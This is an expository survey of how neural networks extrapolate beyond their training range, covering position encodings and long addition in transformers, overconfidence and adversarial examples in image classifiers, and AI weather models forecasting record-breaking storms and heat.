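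Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared RoPE with learned positions in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of up to 16 tokens to output, at every position, the token from three places earlier. At 48 tokens, accuracy was 1.00 with RoPE and 0.37 with learned positions. The network with learned positions remained accurate on the first 16 positions, a third of the sequence, and performed at chance on the rest. Rescaling or interpolating the learned positions after training did not help in a simpler one-layer version of the test.

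Relative encoding alone does not guarantee extrapolation to longer sequences. At length 48 the last token can attend to tokens 47 places back, but training covered distances only up to 15, so the examples contain no evidence that more distant tokens should get low scores. Singh and colleagues found that with softmax, gradient descent still selects a rule whose score peaks at the right distance and stays lower everywhere else. When they removed softmax, the head still fitted short sequences (0.96) but fell to 0.07 at length 48, close to chance. RoPE was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the implicit bias of training.

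A correct rule can still become less reliable on longer inputs, because each extra token adds a little to the softmax total and shrinks the right token's share of attention. In a one-layer head that had to copy the token one place back, the fitted share fell from 0.87 at length 16 to 0.54 at length 48, and accuracy fell to 0.83. ALiBi copied from one place back almost perfectly but failed at two places back, because its bias always favours the nearest token.

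RoPE's advantage also depends on the relevant distance staying the same. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the sequence length at 256 tokens and varied the delay after which a transformer had to copy a passage. All the networks did well on the trained delays of 15 to 25 tokens. On other delays, RoPE did worst and a network with no position encoding did best. Such a network can still infer order because each token attends only to earlier ones. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range of accurate copying, but less than proportionally.

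A different remedy is to bring the longer positions inside the training range. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) drew random numbers between 0 and 1 for each training sequence, sorted them, and used them as the positions of its tokens. At test time they spaced the tokens evenly over the same interval, however many there were. Accuracy at copying strings declined as the strings grew longer, but was still roughly 80% at twice the training length. A transformer with no position encoding got about 20% at one and a half times the training length. The random numbers had to come from the same distribution as the test positions. With a bell-shaped distribution in training and even spacing at test time, accuracy on longer strings was zero.

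### Why long addition is hard

Addition combines several of these difficulties. In "345+678=", the units digits, 5 and 8, are four places apart. For two 20-digit numbers they are 21 places apart, and for two 100-digit numbers they are 101 apart. If a transformer is trained only on numbers of up to 20 digits, its training data contains no digits that far apart, so RoPE alone cannot be expected to help.

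Carrying adds another problem. 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of both numbers. A network that writes the answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes anything. Writing the answer backwards, units first, reduces each step to adding two digits and a carry.

Researchers also usually count a sum as correct only if every digit is right. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 37% of 100-digit sums right.

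Several remedies tell the transformer which digits belong together. Index hints place the same marker before digits of the same place value in both numbers. Abacus embeddings number each digit by its place within its own number, so matching digits get matching positions. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists the results of these and other methods, shown here with those of a method that learns from worked steps:

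| Method | Longest sums in training | Test sums | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | 97.9% |
| Index hints with FIRE, a relative encoding with learned distances | 40 digits | 100 digits | 99% |
| Index hints with RoPE | 40 digits | 100 digits | 0% |
| Fixed bias added to the attention scores | 6 digits | 50 digits | 100% |
| Worked steps, with a network that moves over a grid | 3 digits | up to 2,450 digits | no errors found |

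Index hints failed completely with RoPE, so marking which digits match was clearly not enough. Each of the successful methods for transformers builds in something about how numbers line up, so it is less clear how much they would help with tasks that have a different structure.

### Learning from worked steps

The last row of the table comes from *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025). The network works on a grid of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there, and either moves one square or stays put. The training examples record every symbol that a correct program reads and writes, and every move it makes. The network has to predict the next symbol and the next move.

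For decimal addition, they trained the network on only 225 sums: all 100 pairs of one-digit numbers, the 100 pairs of three-digit numbers that repeat a single digit (such as 777 + 222), and 25 others. The trained network made no errors on any test sum, up to 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory. They tested only about 110 sums at each length, but a 2,450-digit sum takes about 12 million steps, so even one error per million steps would almost certainly have shown up. Multiplication needed 10,000 training examples with up to five digits, and the network then multiplied 180-digit numbers without error.

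A long sum takes more steps than a short one, but the steps are the same. The program for decimal addition has 20 internal states and 12 symbols, so at most 240 combinations of the two can occur, and a small training set can cover all the ones that do. No step takes the network beyond its training range, which explains why it needs so few examples and can handle sums far longer than those it was trained on.

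The drawback is that someone has to supply the worked steps. Papazov and colleagues also gave the network exactly as many hidden units as the program has states. They defend the use of worked steps by citing E. Mark Gold's theorem that no algorithm can learn every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. The theorem does not prove that addition requires worked steps, and an older network, the Neural GPU, learned binary addition without them. After training on about 200,000 examples of up to 20 digits, its best versions handled random sums of 2,000 digits but failed on some short sums with regular patterns.

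Transformers can also write out intermediate steps, called a scratchpad. But at every step they have to find the right digits in a text that keeps getting longer, which brings back the problem of position. The grid network avoids this by moving to the digits it needs.

Looped transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, so a longer problem can get more passes. *Position as Probability* reports that one such model added perfectly with exactly the prescribed number of passes, but that its accuracy fell to zero with fewer or more. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) therefore has the model learn when to stop, and tests this mainly on binary sums of 20 to 60 digits. Even the right number of passes may not be enough. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained standard looped models on expressions nested one or two levels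 deep and supplied the correct depth at test time. On one task, the accuracy of a model with learned positions fell from 1.00 at depth two to 0.10 at depth three.

### Which tasks still fail

Altabaa and colleagues ran the broadest recent tests of transformers that write no intermediate steps. For each task, they tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, training each from five random starts. They counted a task as solved if any trained model scored above 90%, after correcting for chance, at every tested length up to 256. By this generous standard, the transformers solved 6 of the 16 tasks.

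The transformers passed on majority and on checking whether a string contains a given symbol. They failed on binary addition, though the team notes that other researchers had succeeded with position encodings designed for addition. They also failed on reachability, which means determining whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Reachability is almost the same problem as shortest paths, with the lengths left out, but small transformers could not learn it even for graphs with eight nodes. A graph network is wired to match the graph and passes information only along its edges, while a transformer receives a list of edges and has to learn how to use it.

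No position encoding worked best on every task. Sinusoidal positions worked for looking up an item by its number, and relative positions worked for finding what had followed an earlier copy of the same symbol. Checking that brackets match worked with no position encoding at all. The bracket result came from one model in 135, so it shows that a general solution is possible but is weak evidence about whether training will find it.

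The networks failed on parity for a different reason. They could not fit even the training data. With strings of eight symbols and 65,536 examples, their training accuracy was between 50% and 59%. They had not learned the rule, so this result is not a failure to extrapolate.

Part of the difficulty is that a ReLU network's output can have only a limited number of bends. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) studied one-layer transformers that receive only the proportion of 1s in a string. For parity, the output has to flip with every additional 1, so a string of n symbols requires about n bends. No setting of the weights can produce enough bends once n exceeds the number of hidden units by more than one.

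Zhu and Chiang also asked what share of all weight settings, within fixed limits, solve a task exactly at length n. As n grows, the share stays constant for returning the first symbol, shrinks like 1/(n log n) for majority, and shrinks like 1/n³ for looking up the symbol at a given position. Accuracy at ten times the training length followed the same order, at 100%, 83% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In the lookup task, a small error in the weights distorts the attention scores by an amount that grows with the square of the position. Changing the model to prevent this raised lookup accuracy to 85%. The shares did not predict every result, since majority trained equally well with a sinusoidal encoding for which the share shrinks much faster.

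Parity is easy for a network that can carry a state. In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) adds to the transformer a short list of numbers that each token multiplies by a matrix. Parity needs only one number. A 1 multiplies it by −1 and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so its sign gives the answer for a string of any length. This addition gives the transformer a bias for keeping track of a state, which attention lacks. Mohri reports robust length generalization on tasks where standard transformers fail.

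Altabaa and colleagues tested five large language models without reasoning. The models failed on majority and on looking up an item in a long list, two tasks that small transformers had learned when trained on them. When the team let GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, reason before answering, it solved most tasks at sizes up to 128, with exceptions that included binary addition.

### What theory can guarantee

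Examples can determine how a function continues if the set of candidate functions is restricted enough. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) consider transformers without position encodings that round every number to a fixed set of values. They prove that if two such transformers agree on every input up to some length C, which depends on their sizes, they agree on all inputs. So if the learner and the target are both transformers of this kind, a learner that matches the target on every input up to length C also matches it on all longer inputs.

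The proof tracks the two transformers as they read the same string. With fixed precision, their combined state can change only a limited number of times and can never return to an earlier state. Any disagreement must therefore show up within the longest possible chain of changes, whose length is at most C.

The theorem also implies that longer training examples can greatly reduce the number required. Just above the threshold, a random string rarely runs through the whole chain, so the bound requires an enormous number of examples. With two symbols and C = 20, doubling the length of the examples from 20 to 40 reduces that number by a factor of at least 500,000. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, longer examples also reduced the number needed, though by less. In one task, the network had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared, and was tested on strings five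 times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, a few long strings could work better than many short ones.

This is more favourable to data than lsusr's essay, but the guarantee is narrow. Transformers that cannot return to an earlier state cannot compute parity, and with fixed precision they cannot compute majority either. For a larger class that includes majority, there is no general computable formula for how long the examples must be. The theorem assumes an idealised learner that fits all its examples exactly, and its constants are too large to give a useful number for a real model.

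### Calculators and code

A language model can also pass a sum to a calculator, or write and run a short program. A program that adds two numbers is equally short whether they have three digits or three thousand, so the model can write it without going beyond the lengths it trained on. The computer then does the addition, using a rule that programmers wrote to work at any length. For long arithmetic, this is far more reliable than having a transformer work out every digit itself.

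The network has not learned to extrapolate, however. It still has to recognise that the problem calls for addition, and it usually has to copy both numbers into the program. Copying a long string also requires length generalization, and in Shimizu and colleagues' experiments small transformers made frequent errors at twice the trained length. If the model drops a digit, the calculator adds the wrong numbers. A program that reads the numbers directly from a file avoids this risk.

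A tool also requires a rule that somebody can write down. Addition and shortest paths have known algorithms, and gravity can be computed once the masses and positions are known. If nobody knows the rule, there is no program to call, and the network has to extrapolate on its own.

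## Image classifiers and inputs unlike the training pictures

A 100-digit sum is clearly outside the range of a training set of 20-digit sums, but it is much harder to tell when a picture is outside the training range. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and divides its confidence among a fixed list of classes, such as cat, ship and truck. These networks are a standard example of brittleness. One that classifies ordinary test pictures almost perfectly can give a confident answer for random noise, or change its answer when someone alters the pixels very slightly.

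Extrapolation explains some of these failures well, namely high confidence on inputs far from the training data and reliance on cues that held without exception in training, such as the desert behind every camel. It does not explain reliance on cues that were merely common. Whether it explains the failures caused by tiny alterations depends on how broadly the term is defined.

### Almost every new picture is outside the hull

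Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that image classifiers extrapolate practically all the time. They count an input as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A point is outside the hull if there is any direction in which it lies farther out than every training point.

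Marcus's training space, from the copying experiments, limits each feature only to its own training range. If the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit varied independently, a new picture would fall within the range of 50,000 training pictures on every pixel about 97% of the time. Falling inside the convex hull is far more demanding, because the picture must also be within range on every weighted combination of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is 11 trillion points for d = 100 and a 116-digit number for d = 784. The geometric reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional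 ball, over 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius.

Real pictures do not fill a ball, so the team tested three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They reduced the number of dimensions by either cutting out a central patch of each picture or blurring and shrinking it. The share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more dimensions, and was negligible long before they reached the full picture.

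The hull may work better on the features that a network computes from the pixels. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 features that a network pretrained on ImageNet computes for each picture.

| Test pictures inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, also found test pictures outside the convex hull of the training pictures in a 64-dimensional feature space, and called the extent of this extrapolation "significant yet limited".

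Yet classifiers do well on pictures outside the convex hull of their training pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 2018 got 91% of its test pictures right, though nearly all of the test pictures must have been outside the hull. So being outside the hull does not by itself mean that a network will fail. Balestriero and colleagues make the same point and call for better geometric definitions.

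### Distance along the data

An obvious objection is that the convex hull is the wrong test of interpolation. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) illustrates this with the positions of mobile phones, which all lie on the Earth's surface when plotted in three dimensions. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, any new position would lie outside the hull of the others, however many there were, because straight lines between points on the surface run underground. In latitude and longitude, nearly every new position falls among the existing ones, so interpolation here should follow the curved surface.

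Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked inside trained classifiers for a small set of coordinates in which test pictures fall within the convex hull of the training pictures. The classifiers sorted MNIST or CIFAR-10 pictures, and each had 128 units in its last hidden layer. A second network compressed the activity of those units to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed it. Bonnasse-Gahot fed the reconstruction back into the classifier to check whether it stayed accurate. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test pictures were inside the hull. Better classifiers needed fewer numbers.

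One objection to this is that squeezing points into fewer dimensions tends to push them inside the hull, whatever the data. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the rest. None of eight popular methods for plotting data in two dimensions preserved this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check answers part of the objection, since the information the bottleneck discarded was not needed to sort these pictures into ten classes, though it might still matter for stranger ones.

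The more useful result came from the 16-number version, where only about half the test pictures fell inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot could then ask whether being inside predicted a correct answer. It did so unreliably. The distance to the nearest training picture was a much better predictor, and pictures close to the training set but outside the hull tended to come out right. (The exception, for some ways of measuring distance, was a plain MLP on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.)

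Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, studied 109 data sets, many with few features, and concluded that knowing whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data does help in judging predictions. They also note that hull membership is uninformative once there are more features than examples, and that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than one in a sparse region inside it.

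Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right. On this view, most predictions are extrapolation by the hull but close to interpolation along the surface, and networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond that surface. This seems sensible, but distance along the relevant features depends on which features are relevant, and the usual way to find out is to look inside the trained network. Guo and colleagues, whose formula compares inputs by the network's sensitivities to its weights, note that two inputs can be far apart in pixels and close by this measure, or the reverse. A new picture could therefore be close to the training pictures by one network's measure and far from them by another's, even if both networks were trained on the same pictures. If distance is measured only by the network that failed, calling the failure extrapolation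 explains very little.

The definition of the training range used so far avoids this problem. Ordinary test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they are inside the range whether or not they fall inside the hull. That leaves failures on inputs from other sources to explain.

### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input far enough makes a ReLU classifier assign nearly 100% confidence to one class.

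1. The straight pieces of a ReLU network divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, so a ray from the origin cannot leave a region and come back to it. After finitely many crossings it enters a last region and stays there.

2. In that region the score of class k for the input αx is α·(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. One class has the steepest slope along the ray (ties are possible but very rare), so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.

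3. A softmax turns scores into confidence. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the leader's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

Outside the training range, a classifier's outputs continue in straight lines, as in the parabola experiments, and the softmax turns them into confidence that rises with brightness, although nothing in the training data implies that it should. In tests on random noise, the median scaling factor that produced 99.9% confidence was only 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 one.

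Scaled noise is not a valid picture, though, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with bounded values. But when they clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

They also tried a repair, adding noise pictures to the training set with equal confidence in every class as the correct answer. In the stronger version, training first searched the neighbourhood of each noise picture for the variant that made the network most confident, and used that one. These are the average confidences of a CIFAR-10 classifier, where an even spread over ten classes would be 10%:

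| Input | Ordinary training | With altered noise pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| Test pictures altered to cause errors | 100.0% | 63.3% |

The repair did not reduce accuracy. It worked on noise and house numbers but not on photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training pictures. Confidence also kept growing along rays, and noise still reached 99.9% confidence when scaled by a median factor of 45. Like placing sample points in the later period of a physics problem, the repair extended the training range but left the network's behavior beyond it much the same.

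A different architecture changes how a classifier behaves beyond its training data. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on training points, and the bumps fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the data, the network's confidence approaches an even spread across the classes.

A network should not always be unsure about inputs far from its training data. Rocha and colleagues tested predictions for a rippling pattern that depends only on the distance from a centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions, while methods that judge uncertainty by distance from the training data rated them the most uncertain.

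### Drifting towards a constant

The table also shows that confidence on unfamiliar pictures, though too high, is lower than on familiar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied this decline in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Predictions drift towards a constant, which is the best guess without the input. For a classifier, that constant is the share of each class in the training set, and for a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average of the training targets.

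The team used eight data sets, including ImageNet photographs with sketches as the test, skin images from patients in different countries, and product reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant. This held for convolutional networks on pictures and a transformer on text. The reviews are weak evidence because the team kept only those that the classifier got wrong, and a classifier is usually less sure of its mistakes anyway.

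They trace the drift to how a deep network passes signals along. The weights in each layer respond strongly to a small set of directions, which the features of training pictures mostly occupy. Features of unfamiliar pictures point in other directions, so they shrink at each layer. Eventually the output depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds, and in the trained networks these constants alone gave nearly the optimal constant answer. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, a 2025 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, similarly reports that in a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features, house numbers landed closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 pictures.

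Confidence rises without limit in one theorem but fades in these experiments. Rocha and colleagues say the settings differ in that softmax outputs have a ceiling, normalization layers limit the values inside the network, and high-dimensional inputs shrink as they pass through it. But normalization cannot be the whole reason, because Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks without it.

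How an input differs from the training pictures also matters. Hein and colleagues made inputs larger without changing their direction, while Kang and colleagues kept pixel values in the ordinary range and changed what the picture showed, which changes the direction. In a ReLU network without added constants, scaling the input by ten scales every feature by ten. If noise produces features a tenth of the usual size, making it ten times brighter would therefore bring them back to the usual size, and making it brighter still would push them above it. The same network can therefore show both results.

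A related result applies to models such as TabPFN, which compare a new row of a table with example rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that distant rows that give all the examples nearly the same attention all get the same prediction. This fits the experiments with x², where TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of its example outputs, but the proof assumes this nearly equal attention and does not show when it occurs.

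Whether the drift towards a constant prediction is dangerous depends on what the constant is. Kang and colleagues set up a game that paid 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is (1 − 9·4)/10 = −3.5, so a network that predicts rewards should drift towards abstaining, and it did abstain more as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier in the same game almost never abstained, because its constant is a mixture of labels. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible middling answer may do more harm than a wild one, because people are less likely to suspect it.

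### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a network fail. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(the gradient of the error with respect to x).

An attacker can change every input value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the error. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 input values. Suppose the difference between two classes' logits changes by 0.05 per unit of each input, and ε is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes all shift the difference in the same direction, by a total of 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 4.6, which changes the odds between the classes by a factor of about 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the difference by about 0.08.

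These inputs stay very close to a training or test picture, where Bonnasse-Gahot found classifiers most accurate. The classifier's outputs on them do not drift towards the constant either. Kang and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier and found that the features of the altered digits grew, while those of rotated digits shrank. The sum above needs only a steep slope at the picture itself, so it can work without any input going past the edge of the data.

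The case for calling this extrapolation is that real pictures lie on a thin surface and adversarial examples, as Hein and colleagues remark, are typically slightly off it. Training pictures never vary in the directions that lead off the surface, so training doesn't correct the network's slope there, much as it left the weights from Marcus's tenth input unit at their random starting values. If this is right, training a network to give low confidence to inputs off the surface should help against attacks that weren't in its training. It did help somewhat. The networks trained on altered noise, but not on altered photographs, gave altered photographs 63% confidence instead of 100%. But their confidence still distinguished altered CIFAR-10 photographs from real ones no better than chance.

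The hypothesis therefore holds here in a weakened form. Missing data in some directions may leave the slopes uncontrolled, but the way a network continues far from its data, which caused the failures on the parabola and the wave, plays little part. Adversarial training supplies the missing data by adding attacked pictures with their correct labels, which widens the training range by a thin layer around each picture. Yousefzadeh reports that adversarial inputs lie recognizably close to the boundaries between classes in feature space, so a monitor could detect them there, though closeness in pixel space doesn't help.

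### Camels on grass

Freeborn calls it "shortcut learning" when a network relies on surface features, such as texture or background, that happen to go with the right answer in training. Suppose every camel in a training set stands in a desert and every cow in a meadow. Let a shape feature be 1 for camels and 0 for cows, and a background feature be 2 for deserts and 0 for meadows, since the background takes up more of the picture. A linear model should return 1 for camels and 0 for cows.

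Many pairs of weights fit the training examples, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest pair, 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for background. A camel in a meadow then scores 0.2 and is classified as a cow. This input is inside Marcus's training space, because both features occurred in training, but outside the convex hull, which is the line between the two kinds of example. Xu and colleagues attribute such errors to directions like this one that the training data doesn't cover. As with the curves of the first section, the examples were consistent with more than one answer, and the implicit bias led to the wrong one.

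Real cues are rarely perfect. Suppose the shape is readable enough to give the right animal in 90% of pictures, the background matches the right animal in 95%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the background. A learner with unlimited training data would therefore follow the background and be right 95% of the time on similar pictures, but it would misclassify every camel on a farm where they all stand on grass. This is a change of distribution, not extrapolation, because the training set already included camels on grass. More data from the same source would only reinforce the learner's reliance on the background, but data in which the background is misleading more often would help.

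The two problems can also occur together. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. As they added speckled noise, which makes skin look rougher, the estimates rose and moved away from the constant. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, a cue that worked within the training range but raised the estimates for noisy faces outside it.

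In 2025, Ziomek and colleagues ran a more natural test on the same collection of face photographs. They trained networks to estimate age from the features of a frozen image network, using faces from four of the collection's five ethnic labels, and tested them on the fifth, "Others". Adding a layer norm, which limits bad extrapolation by bounding the output, improved the estimates for the unseen group and hardly changed accuracy on the familiar ones. Even with the layer norm, the best network's R² was 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the unseen one.

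## Forecasting weather that breaks records

Record-breaking weather gives an obvious sign that a model may be outside its training range, which is hard to tell with a photograph and an image classifier. If a town's hottest July afternoon in 39 years of data was 38°C and the temperature now reaches 40°C, a model trained on those years has no example of that temperature for that place and month. Forecasting such extremes is also especially important because people prepare for the weather they have already had. In 2026, several teams used records to test whether neural networks extrapolate and reached opposite conclusions. They disagreed about how to score forecasts and whether predicting a local record requires extrapolation at all.

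### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to compute how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell change over a short time, then repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. The model relies on approximate formulas for processes smaller than a cell, such as single clouds. The leading model of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which calls its most detailed single run HRES. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, because small errors in the starting state grow over time.

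An AI weather model learns from examples how the atmosphere changes. Most of these examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by feeding decades of observations through one fixed version of its physics model. ERA5 covers the whole atmosphere on a grid with cells about 28 km wide. GraphCast, a graph network from Google DeepMind, was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state. It makes a five-day forecast by running twenty times, using each output as the next input. Models like this need far less computing power to run than physics-based ones and are often more accurate on average over ordinary weather.

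A physics-based model uses the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a record. A neural network relies only on its training examples and its inductive bias, so how it will behave beyond the record is an open question.

### Hurricanes with the strong ones taken out

The cleanest test controls the model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. ("Gray swan" is their term for a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example.) One version learned from all the data. For another, they removed every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone, so the strongest storms left had winds of at most about 177 km/h. They then tested each version on forecasts of Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023,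 which have winds of at least 252 km/h.

The versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather and weaker storms, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. It had learned from many Category 1 and 2 storms but did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones.

Two more versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both could forecast Category 5 storms with some skill everywhere, including in the basin where they had no strong examples. Sun and colleagues call this translocation, meaning that a model predicts an event unprecedented in one place because it has learned from equally strong or stronger events elsewhere. The network could instead have learned a separate rule for each ocean, since its inputs show where on the globe the weather is.

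According to the team, translocation works only between events with similar dynamics, which the model can identify from how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture vary together. Strong winds in a European winter storm are therefore of little use for learning about hurricanes.

### Dubai, April 2024

On 16 April 2024, some places near Dubai received over 100 mm of rain in twelve hours, more than the city normally gets in a year. Averaged over a square 100 km wide, the rainfall in ERA5 was 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for the same square between 1979 and 2020. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, estimate that such rain occurs about once in 150 years, with an uncertainty range of 38 to over 100,000 years.

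Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, both forecast a peak above 50 mm on the right day. GraphCast still forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, a third AI model, got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

Two of the networks went far beyond the local maximum, and the team considered two explanations. One is what they call extrapolation, in a narrower sense than usual, where the model continues from weaker storms near Dubai to a stronger one. The other is translocation. Four pieces of evidence bear on which explanation is right.

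The training data included stronger storms of the same kind from other regions. The rain came from an extratropical cyclone, a low-pressure system in which warm and cold air meet. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, the data contain many such storms with more than 60 mm of rain in twelve hours, even after the team excluded tropical cyclones. The strongest reached 126 mm. Around Dubai, the wind from the south and the humidity had each reached similar levels before, but never together. Elsewhere in the hemisphere, they had occurred together.

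Second, the team measured how much the forecast for Dubai responds to small changes in each input elsewhere on the globe. In both models, inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence on rain in Dubai six hours later. The team acknowledges that this is weak evidence about translocation, which depends on which past storms shaped the weights, not on which parts of today's weather enter the calculation. A model that applied the same small network to every place, using only local inputs, could still translocate.

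In the third test, the team continued the model's training on data from 2008 to 2017, capping the rain of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per twelve hours and leaving the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm fell from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, which suggests that it had been relying on those storms rather than on weaker ones near Dubai. It still forecast the winds and pressure correctly, and its accuracy over 72 other dates hardly changed. Its forecasts of tropical rainfall, which had not been capped, stayed about the same.

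This is good evidence that GraphCast uses a rule for Dubai that it learned largely in other places. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation in the ordinary sense, because the altered data still contained strong storms, with their rain falsely capped at 30 mm, so any learner would learn that rain stops increasing there. Testing what GraphCast would do with only weaker storms to learn from would require removing the strong ones and training it from the start, as was done with the hurricanes. The team considered that too expensive.

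The fourth test took the five heaviest rain events from similar storms in 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in twelve hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included storms up to 126 mm. The team argues that a model which underestimates rare events inside its training range is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it. But because these storms fall inside the global training range, the errors must have a cause other than extrapolation. One cause is that training favours blurred forecasts. Suppose 90 mm will fall in one of two neighbouring cells, and the data give no way to predict which. A model that forecasts 90 mm in one cell has a squared error of zero half the time and 90² + 90² = 16,200 the other half, for an average of 8,100. A model that forecasts 45 mm in both cells always has a squared error of 45² + 45² = 4,050. Minimising squared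 error therefore favours a forecast of half the true peak in this example.

The team considers this blurring one of the main obstacles to forecasting extreme rain, and it explains FuXi's poor forecast of the Dubai storm better than the storm's rarity does. FuXi could produce a value above the local record, since it forecast 44 mm one day ahead, but its forecasts lose fine detail at longer lead times.

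### 162,751 heat records

Measuring how often AI models succeed requires more than one storm. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counts a heat record each time a land cell outside Antarctica was hotter in 2020 than its highest ERA5 temperature for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heat wave adds many records, because each cell is counted separately at each of two times a day.

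Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and every AI model forecast wind more accurately. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all of the AI models at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first few days.

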